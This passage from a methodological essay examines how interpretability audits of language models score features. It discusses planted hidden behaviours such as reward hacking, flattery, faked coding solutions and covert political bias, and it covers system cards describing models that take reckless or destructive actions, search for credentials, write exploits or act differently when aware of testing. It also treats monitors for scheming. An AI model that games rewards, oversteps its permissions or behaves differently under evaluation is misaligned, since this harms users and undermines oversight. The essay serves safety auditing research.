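is highest, where p is the base rate. This is N only if the two factors in front of the false-alarm rate multiply to 1. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as costly as a false alarm.

Any threshold also discards information. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, criticise forensic procedures that declare a match when two items are similar enough and then report how rare such a match is. This creates a "cliff edge", where a tiny difference in similarity can change the conclusion completely. It also treats a barely adequate match the same as a near-perfect one. Treating a feature as either on or off has the same drawbacks. With enough cases, a researcher can instead estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each level of activation.

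### Reporting the weight of evidence to people

In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations based on the weight of evidence. They gave ten machine learning practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then had them use a tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. The tool displayed the prior log odds separately from the evidence.

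Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer the main questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool showed the relevant probabilities. Some participants confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The study did not compare the tool with one based on another measure, so it can't establish that L is easier to understand than D.

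Forensic scientists have much more experience of reporting L. An examiner who compares two samples states how many times more probable the findings are if the samples share a source than if they do not. The court supplies the prior from the rest of the case. According to Morrison and colleagues, most experts in forensic inference and statistics endorse this approach, as do several professional and official bodies. The part of ISO's standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) on interpreting evidence covers opinions based on human judgement as well as those from statistical models.

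Many guidelines also give likelihood ratios verbal labels. On one scale that Morrison and colleagues describe, a ratio from 10 to 100 is "moderate" support, from 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong", and from 1,000 to 10,000 "strong". The two features in this section would be moderate (79) and moderately strong (495), although the interval for the second extends well into "strong". The bands are arbitrary, and other scales use different ones.

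Examiners' verbal conclusions can also be much stronger than their evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) estimated likelihood ratios from tests in which examiners judged whether two photographs showed the same person. For the pair with the strongest evidence in one test, 30 of 57 examiners chose "strong support" for the same person. The estimated likelihood ratio was about 27, but published scales use that phrase for values of at least 1,000. The tests may have been harder than typical casework. This one also had only eight pairs showing different people, which is too few to demonstrate a ratio in the thousands, but is also a reason not to use words that imply one.

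A more basic objection is that an expert's likelihood ratio depends on the expert's own assumptions. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that Bayesian decision theory covers how people update on their own likelihood ratios, and does not justify a juror in adopting someone else's. The paper recommends reporting the range of values that different reasonable models produce. A feature's firing rates are less subjective because anyone can measure them in a given set of transcripts. But someone still has to choose which good transcripts to include, and the fiction example shows that this choice can halve the likelihood ratio. An auditor could follow the paper's advice by reporting the ratio for several plausible sets of good transcripts.

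Readers may also misunderstand a correct likelihood ratio. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes research in which mock jurors treated ratios of 450 and 495,000 as similarly incriminating. When they read that the evidence offered "weak or limited" support for guilt, they thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how well lay people understand likelihood ratios and concluded that the research does not yet show how best to present the ratios.

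One alternative is natural frequencies, such as "of 180 flagged transcripts, 80 were bad". *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial with 329 participants that compared this format with odds and likelihood ratios for a medical test. Participants found the likelihood ratios harder to understand but rated the test as more accurate when shown them. Natural frequencies include the base rate, which makes them easier to act on, but an auditor has to recalculate them for every population where someone plans to use the feature.

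## Safety audits that use attribution scores

Auditors of language models look for behaviour the developer would not want, or for its cause once someone has seen it. They can examine only a few features closely, so the score they rank by largely determines which ones they examine. OpenAI has ranked features by attribution, and a large public benchmark ranks them by how strongly they fire. Anthropic has mostly moved to other tools in its recent system cards.

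### OpenAI's search for the causes of bad answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, traced the bad answers of two models to individual features. One model had received extra training on inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on other subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they found prompts that sometimes produced a good answer and sometimes a bad one. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from the first model and 148 from the second.

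Their SAEs typically have 2 million features, too many to ablate one by one, so they used a gradient estimate. For a feature with direction d, the score at one token of the prompt is

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's log loss, the negative log of its probability. The score estimates how much the answer's log probability would fall if the feature's value were replaced with its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good answer's score from the bad one's, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the 100 features with the highest results.

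The score for a single answer has the form of R. Subtracting the good answer's score changes that. If p1 is an answer's probability in the normal model and p0 its probability after the replacement, the result is

log[p1(bad)/p1(good)] − log[p0(bad)/p0(good)],

which has the form of L, with one particular good answer in place of "not bad". (This assumes that the log loss is a sum over the answer's tokens. With an average per token, the lengths of the two answers would matter too.) D would be useless here. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, and an answer of 40 such tokens about one in a trillion. On the probability scale, the short answer would count a million times as much as the long one.

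Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and the score uses the feature's activity only on the prompt, so its activity is the same for the good and bad answers. Exactly half of the 70 answers in the first study are therefore bad at every level of the feature's activity, which makes D, L, N and every other confirmation measure zero for every feature. The audit measures only features' effects, and the feature it ranks highest could be of no use for predicting which answer the model will give.

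A high score also doesn't mean that the feature fired. For simplicity, the researchers left out the part of the SAE that decides whether a feature is active, and used the activation's component along d instead.

With so few pairs and so many features, some features could be selected by chance. If no feature had any connection with the behaviour, and each was equally likely to favour either answer in a pair, about 22 of 2 million would still favour the bad answer in at least 30 of 35 pairs. It is therefore essential to test the selected features by steering. The researchers turned each one down in the misbehaving model or up in a separate, well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the 100 features changed the rate of bad answers in the expected direction.

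This part of the finding hardly depends on which measure is used. Every feature starts from the same unsteered rate, so D, R, L and Z all rank the features' effects the same way. The grader and the steering strength could still change that ranking.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their attribution list with one from OpenAI's older method, which picks the features whose activity differs most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers show the usual range of effects for random features, and the number of features outside that range is the same on all four scales. The comparison of averages, however, can depend on the scale. For example, if the unsteered rate is 1%, two features that each raise it to 31% have a lower average D than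 a pair in which one raises it to 71% and the other has no effect (0.30 against 0.35), but a higher average L (5.5 bits against 4.0).

The comparison also involves more than a difference in scores, because the older method uses two models and measures activity, while the new one uses a single model and estimates effects on particular answers. The researchers acknowledge that a score designed to estimate effects could be expected to do at least as well on a test of effects. They also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone, which finds features that could produce an answer even if they were inactive on the prompt. For that reason, they recommend calculating attribution on the model's own answers.

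The same feature ranked first in both studies. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because its direction is close to those of words such as "outrage", the texts that activate it most are political arguments, and steering with it produces incendiary rhetoric. It also had the largest steering effect of the features tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The 53% must mean percentage points, because the well-behaved model in the first study showed no misalignment before steering.

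By D, the feature is a stronger cause of misalignment than of undesirable endorsement, but we can't compare the two effects by L without exact starting rates. An observed rate of zero could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 0.01%. D would be 0.53 in both cases, but the odds would have grown about 1,100-fold in the first and 11,000-fold in the second. The post doesn't compare the two effects, and the two percentages aren't enough to do so.

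The researchers tested at most 200 features per study, so "the strongest feature" means the strongest of those tested, not necessarily of all features. They also steered with one feature at a time, so the sum of the 100 attribution scores would not measure how much of the misbehaviour the group accounts for.

A list of the highest scores also omits features that suppress the behaviour, because their scores are negative. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features related to a helpful assistant became less active after training on bad advice, and that these features promote good behaviour. An audit that looked only for increases in activity would have missed them.

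### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Nobody knows everything about OpenAI's two models, so we can't tell what the audit missed. An auditing game avoids this problem because one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Three of four human teams found it. This result includes no score for any feature, and a team can succeed through interpretability, clever prompts, or both. The game also produced a technique that needs no features, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

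In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

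| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The easiest models to audit were those trained on documents, with the weaker method used to discourage confession. On these, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger method, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

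This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems to be, and it doesn't test attribution scores. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active features at each token, and used a language model to remove features about syntax, as well as tokens whose features had no common theme. How strongly a feature fires doesn't measure support, because a feature that fires just as strongly in the original Llama is no evidence of a planted behaviour, yet it keeps its place in the ranking. Comparing each feature's firing rates in the two models would have let the agent rank features by D, L or N, and might have produced a different list.

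A better list of features would not have prevented every failure. In the models that fake coding solutions, the tool found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were clues to the hidden behaviour. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to guess the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one success with SAEs, on a model from a set that produces text sceptical of AI regulation when the topic is a specific law. The agent guessed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and in 8 of 16 with them, after the SAE had shown features about AI governance and criticism of government. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But there are 56 such comparisons for SAEs alone, and this model was one of the 12 on which the team had tuned its tools. Three other tools had 14 or 15 successes on it.

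The benchmark's success rate is a form of recall. It doesn't account for false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. The rate still limits how reassuring it should be when an audit doesn't find a behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is biased against regulation, and the agent never names this bias when it is absent. If an agent with a success rate of 8 in 16 doesn't name the bias, the probability falls only to 33%. With a success rate of 22.2%, the average across tools for the hardest type of model, it falls to 44%. If the agent sometimes names the bias when it is absent, not naming it is even less reassuring.

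To choose settings for their tools, the team also asked a language model whether each output was strong evidence of the planted behaviour. This judge knew which behaviour had been planted, so when looking for hostility to regulation, it might find a governance feature persuasive in any model. Asking the judge about behaviours that the model doesn't have would show how often it finds strong evidence for an absent behaviour, which is the missing term in the likelihood ratio.

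Steering can create false evidence too. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent wasted time on these confessions.

### Anthropic's system cards, newest first

The newest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. One of its hypotheses is that the model "internally treats the situation as a test" and lets this shape a choice that matters. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, respectively.

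These percentages estimate how common a state is and don't measure support. They rank the models correctly if the process makes the same kinds of error on each model, but it might not. Suppose it detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The true rates would then be 47% for Mythos 5.2 and 37% for Opus 5.5. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the other cases for Mythos 5.2 alone, that model's true rate would be 38%, and most of the difference would disappear. A different cut-off could also change the order.

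A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the state to something the model did, which is a causal claim. The direct test is to suppress the state and see whether the model acts differently. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic has done this before. For Mythos 5.2, cheema's main complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the 43% makes the other safety results too optimistic, or by how much.

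Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating changed because of the models' behavior, so choosing a different measure for features could not have reversed it.

In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Every measure gives the same answer on whether signs of transgression are more common during reckless actions than during permitted ones. How strongly those signs support awareness depends on how often they also appear when the model discusses rules while doing something permitted. Calling the model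 "aware" requires further evidence, because Anthropic warns in the same card that a description of the activations shows only an association with a concept.

The April card for Claude Mythos Preview relied on SAE features more than the other cards did. In one transcript, a feature for concealment fired once as the model wrote its exploit, but no confirmation measure can be calculated from a single case. To calculate one, Anthropic would need to report how often the feature fires when the model writes similar code for legitimate reasons.

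The card's steering experiment with the feature for unsafe code raises a different problem. Turning the feature down and turning it up moderately both reduced the search for credentials. So whichever measure the auditor uses, whether "more of this feature" means more misconduct depends on which two levels are compared.

### How safety cases weigh evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support the claim that a system is safe enough to use. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for such cases, is unusual in using confirmation measures explicitly. The argument in such a case is a tree whose lowest claims rest directly on evidence. If that evidence is weighty enough, the rest of the argument treats those claims as true.

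Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that evidence must distinguish a claim from its negation. They give the example of a program that decides whether software has passed its tests. Suppose the program worked well on the previous version of the software, but the requirements have since changed. Its good record would be just as likely whether or not it can judge the changed requirements, so the record has no weight as evidence that it can. They recommend Good's L and Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of it, partly because people find it easier to judge the probability of an observation given a claim than the probability of a claim given an observation.

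*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) adds more measures and reasons. It uses D and R to avoid crediting the evidence for a high prior. It favors measures that depend only on the prior and the posterior, and rejects Carnap's C because irrelevant evidence can be used to manipulate it. It acknowledges that the measures can rank evidence differently, but describes a benefit of using several. An assessor can calculate R from estimates of the prior and the posterior, or from the probability of the evidence with and without assuming the claim. If the two answers disagree, the assessor has made a mistake. To use L, the assessor has to imagine that the claim is false.

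Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree in practice, because an assurance case needs strong evidence. That agreement is doubtful for safety claims, which are often probable before anyone looks at a feature. The table compares two invented claims and includes Shogenji's measure, 1 − log P(h|e)/log P(h), which Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss.

| | From 95% to 99.5% | From 10% to 50% | Higher |
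|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.045 | 0.400 | Second |
| R | 0.07 | 2.32 | Second |
| L | 3.39 | 3.17 | First |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.83 | 0.80 | First |
| Shogenji | 0.90 | 0.70 | First |

The first claim could be that a model doesn't hide errors from its users. The evidence removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, yet D and R make it look negligible. If a safety case required a D of at least 0.1, no evidence could meet that requirement for a claim that was already 95% probable. L is a much better measure for such claims.

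If a safety case splits a claim into two independent parts and each part passes a threshold on Shogenji's measure, their conjunction passes it too. This is not always true of D. If evidence raises the probability of each part from 10% to 50%, the probability of their conjunction rises from 1% to 25%. D is then 0.40 for each part but only 0.24 for the conjunction, while Shogenji's measure is 0.70 for all three.

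Assurance 2.0 also separates "something measured" from "something useful", and Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to judge how well the evidence supports the useful claim. Their example is a wartime survey of bullet holes in American aircraft, which covered only aircraft that had returned. Among the named parts, the fuselage had the most holes per square foot (1.73) and the engine the fewest (1.11). The engine needed the armour, because aircraft hit there had mostly been lost. Feature labels have a similar gap because they usually come from texts on which the feature fired. In a safety case, "the deception feature stayed silent in every test" is the measured claim, and "the model did not deceive anyone" is the useful one.

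*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. It found that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient weight and no procedure for estimating the probabilities, so experts must decide both. One small fragment of the argument had seven independent parts, all of which had to be true, so 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part.

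Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small language model, playing experts in different fields, to estimate the probability of several objections. The average estimate for the objection that models scheme and evade fine-tuning was 19%. For illustration only, this can serve as the prior for an auditor who monitors a feature that would fire during the audit with a probability of 80% if the model were scheming and 1% if it were not. If the feature stays silent, the probability of scheming falls from 19% to 4.5%. To bring it down to 0.7%, as 99.3% confidence requires, the feature would have to fire with a probability of about 97% if the model were scheming. This calculation depends on L for the feature's silence, not on its much larger L for firing, which is 6.3 bits.

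Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise against taking such numbers literally. They usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high", and use overall probabilities mainly to compare arguments. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) presents a newer way to combine confidence across the parts of an assurance case, but it can't supply a missing firing rate.

### What a report would need to state

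Fitelson's two remedies were to rely only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable measure, or to name a measure and defend it. A reader can check either if an audit states the following:

1. The output, including whether one case is a token, an answer or a transcript, and who or what judged whether the output occurred.
2. The set of cases, with the base rate of the output and a description of the cases without it.
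3. The four counts for each reported feature, taken from cases that played no part in choosing it, and the number of features searched.
4. The scale of any effect score, such as probability or log odds, and how the auditor averaged it over prompts.
5. The value that replaced the feature, or the steering strength, with the rate of the output before and after.
6. The feature's rank under D, L and N.

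Three measures are enough for the last item, because the main disagreements are between D and L across behaviours, and between N and both of them even within one behaviour. The next table applies these measures to the rare and common deception features from earlier sections and to an invented flattery feature. Of the 10,000 transcripts, 100 contain deception and 3,000 contain flattery.

| | Rare deception feature | Common deception feature | Flattery feature |
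|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 12 | 180 | 2,800 |
| Correct firings | 10 | 80 | 2,660 |
| D | 0.823 (1st) | 0.434 (3rd) | 0.650 (2nd) |
| L | 8.95 (1st) | 6.31 (2nd) | 5.47 (3rd) |
| N | 0.100 (3rd) | 0.790 (2nd) | 0.867 (1st) |

An audit that called the rare deception feature its strongest finding would be right under D and L but wrong under N. If the audit reported the counts instead of only one score, readers could see this and calculate any other measure they preferred.

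OpenAI's attribution audit covers most of the list. It gives the behaviour, the number of pairs, the scale, the replacement value, the size of its shortlist and the formula. It doesn't give the rate at which each model gave bad answers on the chosen prompts. A reader would need this rate to rescore the features by their effect on it, because prompts on which the model misbehaves half the time would count for much more than those on which it rarely does. The four counts don't apply to the paired answers, but anyone who wanted to use the "provocative" feature as a detector would need them first.

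Supplying this information takes little extra work. An auditor who has already run a feature on a set of transcripts has the counts and can compute the three ranks with a few lines of code. Interventions take more work, but audits that include them already record the rates before and after.

### Is faithfulness the larger problem?

Many interpretability researchers would say that the choice of measure is a minor worry. Their main concern is faithfulness, whether a tool's output matches what the model is doing. If it doesn't, even the best measure will be summarising inaccurate output.

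*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) strongly supports this view. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. In the December update, the team shifts its focus to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, after a complete account had proved difficult to reach. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposes judging methods by whether they solve practical problems.

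Lindsey also says the need is growing because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors can learn less from reading what it writes. And after several incidents with real systems, Anthropic wants to know what its models were "thinking" when they acted. Investigators can't calculate a rate from a single incident, and they depend heavily on the tool being right.

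Changes to a tool can matter as much as changes to a score. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging gradients over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions were corrupting the average. They grouped similar activations and discarded the groups that gave poor results, which made the lens more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Choosing between D and L could not have corrected those readings. They present the improvement as an early result.

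Unfaithfulness can greatly reduce the share of a tool's reports that are correct. Suppose a tool reports "concealment" in 80% of the transcripts that contain it and in 1% of the others. With a base rate of 1%, 45% of its reports are correct. If the tool also reports concealment at random in 5% of transcripts, the likelihood ratio falls from 80 to 14, and only 12% of its reports are correct. If an auditor is ranking several tools or features for one behaviour, switching between D and L would not change the ranking.

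The objection therefore holds for audits of a single behaviour and for single incidents. It is weaker for audits that compare behaviours, because D and L would still disagree even if the tool were perfectly faithful. The metric also mattered more than any other single setting in Mahale's comparison of circuits, although those metrics differed in more than scale.

A tool that invents concepts has a high false-alarm rate, and one that overlooks them has low recall. Both faults lower N. Researchers could measure both rates for a feature, a probe or a translating system by testing it on models with planted behaviours and on matching models without them, before anyone relies on it in a safety case.
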